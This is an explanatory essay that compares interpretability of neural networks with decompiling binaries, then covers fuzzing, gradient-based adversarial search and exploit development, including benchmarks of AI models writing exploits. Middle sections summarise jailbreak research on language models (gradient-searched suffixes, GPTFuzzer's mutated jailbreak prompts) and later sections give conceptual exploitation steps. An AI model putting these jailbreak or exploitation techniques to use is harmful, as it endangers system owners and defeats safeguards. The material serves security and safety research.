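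Researchers had largely given up on treating a single neuron as the counterpart of a variable by 2023, although it is the obvious candidate. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

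The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, and it can do so by giving each feature a direction in the activations that involves several neurons at once. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can use the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2),

which are 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching entry of that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −½ for both B and C. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves exactly the right answer. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (½, √3/2), and A and B each read ½ instead of 1.

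This arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together, and with thousands of neurons it can represent far more features than neurons. But it makes the neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron in the example has an activation of 1 for A and −½ for B or C, so someone who studies it alone will see it respond to three unrelated things.

Researchers undo superposition with sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to rebuild the original network's activations from a long list of candidate directions, using only a few for any one input. If the training succeeds, most of these directions, called features, stand for one thing each, and people or language models name them by looking at the texts that activate them. This roughly resembles decompilation, in which a decompiler recovers variables and an analyst renames them. However, a conventional decompiler gives the same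 variables each time it runs on the same binary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the known failures of sparse autoencoders that the features change with the random numbers used at the start of training, and that one feature can split into several.

### From features to circuits

Researchers also want to know how a network's features act on one another, because a list of features doesn't explain the network any more than a list of variables explains a program. They call a group of connected features that does a particular job a circuit.

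In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model. They trained a replacement for part of the network, using 30 million features instead of the original neurons. For a given prompt, they calculated which features had raised or lowered which others on the way to the answer. They kept the original attention layers, which move information between words, and corrected the replacement's errors with terms that nobody can interpret.

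Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". In the traced graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. A direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributed. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento".

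They also found that the model sometimes plans rhymes. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Suppressing or replacing such features changed the line's last word. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

These interventions resemble changing a value in a debugger to see whether the program behaves as expected. But a decompiler's graph of a function shows every path the function can take, whereas Lindsey and colleagues' graph shows only how the model handled one prompt. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

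Some of the tests were also weaker than they look, because the method holds earlier layers of the network at chosen values during an intervention, which guarantees some of the effects it predicts in those layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in the model's answers, such as from Austin to Sacramento.

### The dispute over neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, including a circuit found with Olah in 2019 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to read. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination". According to *Media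 Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article on the essay, the cat-and-car neuron simply responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

Cammarata attributes most of the mess in Inception v1 to its design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also reports preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

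Cammarata thinks neurons that still seem to mix meanings often started with one meaning and expanded from it. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would probably call it polysemantic.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a stricter judge might count these as separate jobs. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but both the models and the tools have changed since.

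Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later made more systematic measurements at Goodfire in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they set the weakest 92.2% of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's neuron activations to zero each time it processed text, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. An analyst could therefore ignore most neurons on any given input without losing much. They found that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates, but they acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

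Research from Anthropic's fellows program supports a similar conclusion using a different method. A neuron in a language model becomes active on certain inputs and then adds something to the information that later layers receive. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

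A helper function in a program may likewise have unrelated callers, and an analyst names it after what it does. Some neurons may have looked polysemantic because researchers labeled them by the contexts that activate them, which is like naming a function after its callers.

Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the test of dropping weak neurons on 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. Within the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token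 and the largest about 286,000. The post does not test the 90% figure.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its priority from that goal to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for misbehavior. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

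Both sides could be right. Suppose an analyst has correctly named every variable in a binary, and 286,000 of them take part in each step. The names would help a great deal, but the analyst would still have to work out how the variables interact, and nobody could follow that many interactions by hand. Readable neurons would make it easier to answer a narrow question about a network, and Yona analyzes binaries by asking such questions. An attacker may need no more than that, and some published attacks started from a few features.

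### Checking an explanation without an original

Mantovani and colleagues had the source code, so they could determine that 28 of 42 detections survived decompilation. They could also change the pseudocode step by step until it matched the original and see which difference had misled a tool. Decompiler developers can do the same on as many programs as they like by compiling code they already have. No such test exists for an ordinary trained network, because it has no original to compare against.

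Plausible explanations of neural networks are easy to produce. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Several common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

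One way to test a description of a neuron is to use it to predict the neuron's behavior. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then gave the descriptions to another model, which could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Meaningless descriptions would be unlikely to produce these results, but a wrong description could still work on ordinary text and fail on the unusual inputs an attacker would look for.

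Researchers can also build a network from a known program. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, translates small human-written programs, for tasks such as sorting a list or counting how often a symbol occurs, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Since the researchers know which part of the network holds which variable, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it, much as a decompiler's developer can check its output against the original source. A method that fails on Tracr's networks has a serious problem, but it may still fail on a trained model even if it passes this test, because compiled weights are far more orderly than trained ones.

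In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried a different substitute, training small language models with most of their weights forced to zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a particular task and studied what was left. In one task, the model had to close a string in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to follow from beginning to end. Some neurons detected the opening mark and whether it was single or double, and a later attention step copied this information to the place where the string had to close.

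These models learned from data, so they are closer to real language models than Tracr's are, and their circuits are small enough for people to check every connection. They still have no source code, and their sparsity makes them less capable. The researchers could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Using sparse models to explain ordinary ones has so far given only preliminary results, so someone who downloads a large open model today still gets a dense network with no original to check it against.

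## Searching for failures with feedback: fuzzing and gradients

An attacker can make a program or a neural network fail without understanding how it works, by trying inputs and using the results to decide what to try next. How well this works depends largely on how much the attacker learns from each try.

### The fuzzing loop

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, made coverage-guided fuzzing one of the most common ways to search software for flaws. A user gives AFL one or more sample files. AFL picks a file, changes it slightly at random, for example by flipping a few bits or deleting a block, and runs the target program on the result. If the program crashes, AFL saves the file for a person to examine. If the file makes the program do something that no earlier file did, AFL adds it to the queue for further changes. Otherwise, AFL discards it. AFL often repeats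 this loop hundreds of times a second or more. AFL++, its volunteer-maintained successor, has the same basic design, which *The afl-fuzz approach* in the AFL++ documentation describes as a brute-force fuzzer combined with a very simple genetic algorithm.

To detect new behavior, AFL records each step the program takes from one block of code to another. Suppose one file takes the program through blocks A, B, C, D and E, and another takes it through A, B, D, C and E. The program runs the same five blocks both times, but the second file adds the steps from B to D, D to C and C to E, so AFL keeps that file. AFL also counts roughly how often each step occurs. Taking a step twice instead of once counts as new, but taking it 48 times instead of 47 doesn't.

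In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and a program that reads JPEG images. When AFL changed the first byte to 255, the program took a slightly different path, so AFL kept the changed file. It then changed that file further and found that a second byte of 216 led deeper into the program. Every JPEG file starts with these two bytes, and AFL found them without any JPEG-specific code. After about six hours on an eight-core computer, AFL produced its first valid picture, a blank gray strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall.

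AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, an old description of AFL, gives figures for GNU patch, a program that applies edits to text files. The starting file reached 156 blocks of code. Random changes without feedback raised this to 228, while the full feedback loop raised it to 1,765 in a comparable number of runs.

AFL keeps every file that makes the program do something new, and doesn't rank files by how close they come to a crash. A fuzzer can't measure how close it is to a flaw that nobody has found yet. *Registered Report*, a study that tests AFL's design choices separately, found that relying on a score alone did not help, and that novelty is still the best test of which files to keep.

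### Guessing four bytes

Suppose a program crashes only on the input `bad!`, and it checks the four characters one at a time, stopping at the first wrong one. Böhme (2023) uses this example in a talk on the efficiency of fuzzing. Each character is one byte with 256 possible values, so a random guess is right once in 256<sup>4</sup> = 2<sup>32</sup> tries, or about 4.3 billion.

With coverage, the fuzzer gets feedback after each correct byte, because the program then goes on to the next comparison. A tester who knows which byte to work on needs at most 256 tries for each of the four bytes, or 4 × 256 = 1,024 in total, compared with up to 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) without feedback.

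A real fuzzer has no information about which byte to change. If it picks one of the four positions and one of the 256 values at random, it makes the right change once in 1,024 tries on average. If it also always works on the file that has got furthest, it needs about 4,096 tries for all four bytes. If it chooses evenly among the files it has saved, it spends half its tries on the wrong file during the second step, two thirds during the third and three quarters during the fourth. The total is then 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240, close to Böhme's figure of about 10,000.

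| Search method | Expected number of tries |
|---|---|
| Random guesses without feedback | 4,294,967,296 |
| Coverage, choosing evenly among saved files | 10,240 |
| Coverage, always changing the most advanced file | 4,096 |
| Feedback on one known byte at a time | at most 1,024 |

Böhme's computer can make four billion random guesses in 6.3 seconds, so even the blind search would find this flaw. At that speed, guessing eight bytes at random would take more than 850 years, whereas the coverage-guided search that always changes the most advanced file would need about 16,000 tries.

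The choice of file also matters. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, found that most of AFL's tries exercise the same few paths, often the ones that reject invalid files. They changed AFL to spend more effort on files that take rare paths. In 24-hour tests, their version exposed three vulnerabilities that AFL missed and exposed six others about seven times faster than AFL did.

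This depends on the program checking one byte at a time. If it compares all four bytes in a single operation, the fuzzer can't distinguish three correct bytes from none, and the search is back to 4.3 billion tries. *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016) describes a workaround in which the compiler splits a large comparison into several smaller ones. Splitting comparisons doesn't help with every kind of threshold. Fuzzers probably missed the FFmpeg flaw partly because counting up to 65,536 slices runs the same code repeatedly, and AFL treats all counts of 128 or more as equal.

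### What it costs to lack the source

A tester who has the source code can have the compiler insert the coverage probes. The compiler gives each block a random number and adds a few instructions to it. When the block runs, these instructions combine its number with that of the previous block and add one to the matching entry in a table of 65,536 counters, which AFL reads after each run. Two different transitions between blocks sometimes share a counter, but this is rare except in large programs.

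Without the source, the tester has to put the probes into machine code. An emulator such as QEMU can add them as it translates the running program, which works on most programs but is slow. A binary rewriter adds them before the run. It has to find the blocks and insert instructions without breaking any jumps, so it depends on the same reconstruction that makes disassembly difficult.

In *Breaking Through Binaries* (2021), Nagy, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues introduced a rewriter called ZAFL. They measured how much longer eight programs took to run, on average, with each coverage-tracking method than with none.

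| Method | Needs source code | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| AFL's compiler | Yes | 24% |
| ZAFL | No | 27% |
| AFL-Dyninst (an older rewriter) | No | 88% |
| AFL-QEMU (emulation) | No | 256% |

In 24-hour trials on the same programs, ZAFL found 26% more distinct crashes than AFL-Dyninst and 131% more than AFL-QEMU. ZAFL's speed was only part of the reason, because it also splits up large comparisons. On five closed-source programs, it found 55% more crashes than AFL-Dyninst and 38% more than AFL-QEMU, although the second difference was not statistically significant. AFL-Dyninst had left more than half of the blocks without probes in four of the five programs. In one of the five, the disassembler IDA Pro, ZAFL exposed a memory error after 2.3 hours on average and AFL-Dyninst after 23.7 hours, while AFL-QEMU never found it.

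Current advice is a little different because emulation has improved. AFL++'s *Fuzzing binary-only targets* recommends first trying to run many inputs through a single process, one after another, under QEMU or the similar tool FRIDA. This is still roughly two to five times slower than using compiler-inserted probes, and some programs can't be run this way. The next choice is a rewriter such as ZAFL, which typically reaches 90–95% of the speed of compiler-inserted probes. However, rewriters don't work on every program, and binaries altered with Dyninst crash more often than not.

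When a fuzzer runs slower, its code coverage falls by proportionally less than its speed. In *Scalable Fuzzing of Program Binaries with E9AFL*, Gao, Duck and Roychoudhury ran AFL for 24 hours on each of five programs. With compiler probes, AFL reached 17.3% of the lines of code. With emulation, it ran at about a fifth of the speed but still reached 15.0%. With their own rewriter, it ran at 77% of the speed it had with compiler probes and reached 16.6%.

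Böhme's data may explain why the loss is so small. Each additional vulnerability takes more work than the last, so finding new ones at a constant rate requires exponentially more machines. If every doubling of effort finds about the same number of new flaws, a fuzzer running five times slower misses the flaws that a little over two doublings would have found. The lack of source code thus seems to hinder fuzzing less than it hinders the static analysis tools that Mantovani and colleagues tested on decompiled programs, although the measures aren't directly comparable.

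### Solving for the next input

AFL records which code ran but not the conditions an input would have to meet to reach other code. White-box fuzzing uses those conditions. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2016) describes how Microsoft did this with a tool called SAGE. SAGE runs a program on a valid file and tracks how the program's values depend on the bytes of that file. At each branch, it records the condition that decided which path the program took. It then reverses one condition, keeps the earlier ones, and uses a constraint solver, which solves systems of equations and logical conditions, to look for a file that satisfies them all.

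Suppose a program adds 3 to its input *x* and crashes if the result is 13. A random 32-bit number triggers the crash about once in 4.3 billion tries. SAGE runs the program with *x* = 0 and records the condition *x* + 3 ≠ 13. It then reverses the condition to *x* + 3 = 13, and the solver returns 10. This works whether the program compares the bytes one at a time or all at once.

On large programs, this is slow. In one case, an Office application read a 47-kilobyte file and executed about 1.5 billion instructions. SAGE tried to reverse 25,958 conditions, and the solver found a new file for 2,980 of them. The rest were impossible to reverse, mostly because doing so would contradict something the program had already checked. The whole process took about an hour, or 1.2 seconds per new file. AFL can often run hundreds of files in 1.2 seconds.

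Microsoft thought SAGE was worth the computing time, which had passed 400 machine-years by 2012. SAGE found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing exposed during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran it last, so other methods had already missed those bugs. Although SAGE is called "white-box", it works on binaries and doesn't need the source code.

Fuzzing takes less computation than tools like SAGE, yet it can find bugs they miss. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury compared their improved AFL with KLEE, a well-known tool of the same general type as SAGE, on programs from KLEE's original evaluation. KLEE was quicker on six of the nine known errors, but the fuzzer found five new bugs that KLEE did not. They recommend using both.

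Constraint solving also works on small neural networks. A neuron that replaces negative values with zero has two cases, much like an `if` statement, and a solver can handle both. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used this to check aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such neurons each. But 300 neurons already allow up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of cases, and large language models have far more neurons.

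### The gradient

Coverage shows when an input passes a check, but not whether a failing input is getting closer. In the four-byte example, changing the first character from `x` to `c` does not increase coverage, even though `c` is next to the correct character, `b`, in the alphabet. The program behaves the same for all 255 wrong values.

Neural networks usually respond more gradually than ordinary software, because training relies on calculating the effects of small changes. Anyone who has the weights can therefore use the gradient, a kind of feedback that software does not provide. A developer who trains a network this way cannot easily remove this feedback.

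A network with no layers except a single weighted sum shows how much this helps. Let the score be

*s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>1000</sub>*x*<sub>1000</sub>,

where each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. The gradient of *s* is simply the list of weights. An attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. If they raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, every change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score. Together the 1,000 changes add 1.0.

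If the attacker chooses the directions at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √1000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. Only about one random choice in a thousand raises the score by 0.1 or more, and only one in 2<sup>1000</sup> raises it by 1.0. The advantage of making all the changes push the same way grows with the size of the input, because their combined effect is proportional to the number of changes, while the typical effect of random changes is proportional only to the square root of that number.

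An attacker without the weights could still work out the directions here by changing one input at a time and watching the score, which takes 1,001 queries. With the weights, one gradient calculation gives all 1,000 directions and takes about as much computation as running the model a few times. The gradient saves much more work on images, because a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers.

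Real networks are not weighted sums, so the gradient changes with the input. Attackers usually take a small step, recalculate the gradient and repeat. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that image networks are nevertheless close enough to linear for many tiny changes to add up. This would explain how a network can give a new label to an image that looks the same to a person.

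Gradient search requires the attacker to choose an output and express that goal as a number to increase, such as the probability of a particular label. Fuzzing doesn't require this because a fuzzer can treat any crash as a failure, whatever the program is for, whereas a network that gives a wrong answer finishes its calculation normally. Gradient search can also get stuck where every small change lowers the number, although a larger change would raise it.

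### Why gradients help less with text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only replace a token with another from the vocabulary. The gradient indicates how a token's embedding should change to raise the score, but it is reliable only for small changes, and the embeddings of other tokens may be far away.

Suppose a single number *x* represents a token, the score is *x* − *x*²/2, and the current token is at *x* = 0. The slope there is 1, so a small increase in *x* raises the score, and at *x* = 1 the score would be 0.5. But if the nearest token in that direction is at *x* = 3, its score is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, which is worse than the starting score of 0.

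The gradient can still narrow the search. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 2.6 million ways to replace one token in a 20-token passage. A single gradient calculation roughly estimates the effect of each replacement, and running the model on a few of the most promising shows which ones help.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a search of this kind to look for added text that would make chatbots output an exact harmful sentence. The search succeeded for 88% of the sentences on Vicuna, an open chatbot, and 57% on Llama 2, compared with 25% and 3% for an earlier gradient method. Two methods that treated tokens as continuous quantities for part of the search never succeeded. Success evidently depends a great deal on how the attacker handles the jump between tokens.

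Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked in *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* what it means when such a search fails. They built test cases in which brute force showed that a harmful input existed, but the gradient methods of the time often failed to find it. On models that also accept images, attacks that changed the pixels succeeded easily. The models in both studies are old, and better search methods have appeared since, but the difference between pixels and tokens still matters when interpreting such tests. A gradient search over text that finds nothing is weak evidence that no harmful input exists.

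### A smooth copy of a program

Because gradients are useful, researchers have tried to obtain them for ordinary software. Dongdong She, Kexin Pei and colleagues (2019) built a fuzzer called NEUZZ, which trains a small neural network to predict from the bytes of a file which steps between blocks a program will take. Unlike the program, the network has a gradient, which indicates which bytes most influence a given step. NEUZZ changes those bytes and runs the real program on the modified file.

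Dongdong She and colleagues reported that NEUZZ found 31 previously unknown bugs in ten programs and reached three times as much new code as competing fuzzers in 24 hours. One reason to be cautious about the idea is that the network learns from files the fuzzer already has. If none of them starts with `b`, the network has no example of what happens after the first check in the four-byte program, so its gradient can point past that check only by luck.

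*Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) tested earlier claims about neural program smoothing, using more than 11 years of CPU time and 5.5 years of GPU time, and concluded that the original results did not hold. The researchers also wrote an improved version of NEUZZ, but ordinary coverage-guided fuzzers almost always beat it too.

NEUZZ's developers rejected this in a 2024 reply, attributing the poor results to bugs in the re-evaluation, including mistakes in collecting training data and counting results. After correcting these, they found that NEUZZ consistently did better than AFL on the same set of programs. The dispute is not settled, but they emphasize the comparison with the original AFL. Only a clear advantage over AFL++ would justify training a network for every program, and the 2023 study makes that advantage look unlikely.

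### Neuron coverage

Pei and two other members of the NEUZZ team had earlier applied an idea from software testing to neural networks. Code coverage, the measure fuzzers usually use, is almost useless on a neural network because nearly all of the network's code runs on every input. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose activation goes above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Ten randomly chosen inputs typically ran all of a network's code but activated no more than about a third of its neurons.

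DeepXplore used disagreement between networks as its oracle, so a person didn't have to check each answer. It took several networks trained for the same task and used gradients to search for images that made one network answer differently from the others and also activated unused neurons. It found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network correctly turned left on a road scene but turned right, toward the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

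These errors were real, but they don't show that neuron coverage helped much, because the search also targeted disagreement directly. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) raised neuron coverage by adding a term to existing gradient attacks that rewarded more varied activations. Higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural test images and a stronger bias toward particular answers.

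The analogy probably fails because a neuron is not much like a line of code. When a program runs a line for the first time, it does something new. A neuron that crosses a threshold has only produced a larger number than usual, and the tester chooses the threshold. A network can also fail because of an unusual combination of neurons that have each been active before on other inputs.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) later found that gradient attacks exposed more defects than coverage-guided methods and were more useful for making networks robust. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with a larger network and higher-resolution images and reached the same conclusion. However, retraining on the failures found by gradient attacks did not repair those found by coverage-guided methods, so the two approaches don't expose quite the same problems.

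Parts of the fuzzing loop have proved more durable than neuron coverage. *TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019) keeps an input if it produces activations far from any seen before. It found inputs that made networks output invalid numbers, a failure about as easy to recognize as a crash. *GPTFuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) does not use coverage. It applies AFL's queue and random changes to jailbreak prompts, and a second model judges whether each attempt worked. It reported success rates above 90% against versions of ChatGPT and Llama 2 that are now several generations old, without access to their weights.

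### Searching without understanding

Zalewski's fuzzer produced a JPEG without any description of the format, and gradient search works without an explanation of the network. The attacker chooses a score, and the software that trained the network can calculate how changes to the input would affect it. The attacker doesn't need to know which neurons matter, whether each has one meaning or several, or why a change to the input works.

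Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1), the network with the cat-and-car neuron. It labeled a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence. They changed every pixel by an amount too small to see, in the direction given by one gradient calculation, and the network labeled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. More than a decade later, Cammarata was still revising the explanation of what that network's neurons do.

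## From a flaw to a working attack

The altered panda photograph was a complete attack as soon as the search produced it. In software, a search often produces only an input that crashes the program. A crash can be harmful by itself, as with the OpenBSD flaw, which let anyone shut down a server. But attackers who want to read someone's files or run their own code have to turn the crash into control of the program, which can take much longer than finding the crash.

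### From a crash to control

The attacker first repeats the crash to confirm it, then works out which parts of the input affect what goes wrong. Suppose a long message makes a program write past the end of a buffer. If the attacker can choose what the program writes and where, they have a limited, reusable ability that exploit developers call a primitive. Another common primitive is reading memory at a chosen address.

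A single write can be enough to take over a program, because programs keep lists of the addresses of functions they will call later. An attacker who replaces one of these addresses chooses what the program runs when it makes that call.

Operating systems make this harder with address randomization, which loads a program at a different place in memory each time. An attacker who can write anywhere then doesn't know where the list is. A second flaw can reveal its location. Suppose that flaw leaks the address of a function that always lies 5,000 bytes after the start of the program. If the leaked address is 1,205,000, the program starts at 1,200,000, and the attacker can calculate the location of everything else in the program. Carlini and colleagues say this is why exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, combine several flaws. They report nearly a dozen cases in which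 Mythos Preview combined two, three or four.

Other defenses block other steps. A stack canary is a secret value placed after a buffer. The program checks this value before the function returns and stops if an overflow has changed it. A browser's sandbox restricts the process that runs a website's code, so an attacker who takes over that process needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

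These defenses don't remove the original flaw, and they don't always apply. The function with the FreeBSD flaw had no canary, though someone reading the source code might have expected one to make the flaw harmless. FreeBSD's compiler setting added canaries only to functions with arrays of characters, and the programmer had declared this buffer as an array of whole numbers. FreeBSD also did not randomize the kernel's address. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of the server. In Linux, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but it had not managed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans.

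### Finding and exploiting are separate skills

An experiment on the Firefox browser tested finding flaws and exploiting them separately. In early 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search nearly 6,000 of Firefox's source files. Within two weeks, it found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated as high severity. Anthropic then gave the model these flaws and asked it to exploit them by reading and writing a file on the target machine. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

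Anthropic later turned this into a standard test. According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the company's results, each model receives 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and makes five attempts at each, for a total of 250. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 attempts. In 29 more, it gained control of a register, a small storage slot in the processor. Since Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes, its success can't come from being better at finding flaws. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so none of these exploits would have taken over a normal user's computer.

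Carlini and colleagues also grade crashes on a five-level scale, from level 1, a basic crash, to level 5, complete control over what the program runs next. They ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 in about 100, but level 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5.

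*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the path from flaw to working attack into smaller stages. It tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with all of V8's usual defenses on. The models were also given the published fix for each flaw, which real attackers can use too. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports Firefox exploits built from such fixes for roughly $1,000 each. The table covers five of the nine models and shows the number of flaws for which each model reached each stage in at least one of three runs.

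| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained a primitive inside V8's sandbox | Gained one outside it | Ran their own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent may fail to exploit a flaw because the flaw is impossible to exploit. *CyberBinGym* (2026) avoids this problem by looking at 22 tasks that at least one AI agent had solved. OpenAI's Codex exploited 20 of them and got no further than a crash on the other 2. Claude exploited 6 and stopped at a crash on 13, while Kimi exploited none and stopped at a crash on 17. These figures show agents stopping at a crash when more was possible, but they are a poor measure of how hard exploitation is in general because they only cover tasks that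 an agent had solved.

Standard defenses greatly reduce the number of vulnerabilities that even the best models can exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it. With the defenses off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them within two hours each. When retested on those 157 with the defenses on, it exploited 45. GPT-5.5's count fell from 120 to 21.

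These results date from May 2026, and models have improved quickly since. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) gives a score almost three times Mythos Preview's 17.5%, although the test conditions may have differed. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that finds, exploits and patches flaws. In one run, it confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary Linux user gain full control of the machine, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The best models can now both find and exploit flaws, though these are still different tasks.

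### The oracle for memory errors

All of these experiments need an oracle, a test for whether an input has caused a failure. For memory errors, the usual oracle is AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program during compilation. It marks the memory around each buffer as off limits and stops the program at the first access to a marked area. If a program writes 17 bytes into a 16-byte buffer, the extra byte may cause no visible problem in normal use, but AddressSanitizer reports it.

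A bug that AddressSanitizer reports is almost certainly real. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from Opus 4.6, and Carlini and colleagues write that every one described a real bug. But AddressSanitizer does not determine whether an attacker could use a bug. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs found by Claude, only 22 of which were security flaws.

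A memory checker can also understate a flaw's severity because it reports only the first bad access. An automated testing tool had classified a Linux kernel flaw as an out-of-bounds read, but the flaw also caused a later write to the same memory, which is far more useful to an attacker. Mythos Preview exploited the flaw to gain full control of the machine.

The later steps also have reliable oracles. Lee and Brumley's grading program tests whether an exploit can read memory by putting a random number at an address and checking whether the exploit returns it. The program runs this test three times with different numbers, so an exploit can't pass by guessing or repeating an old answer. Exploit developers can therefore confirm each primitive before they build on it.

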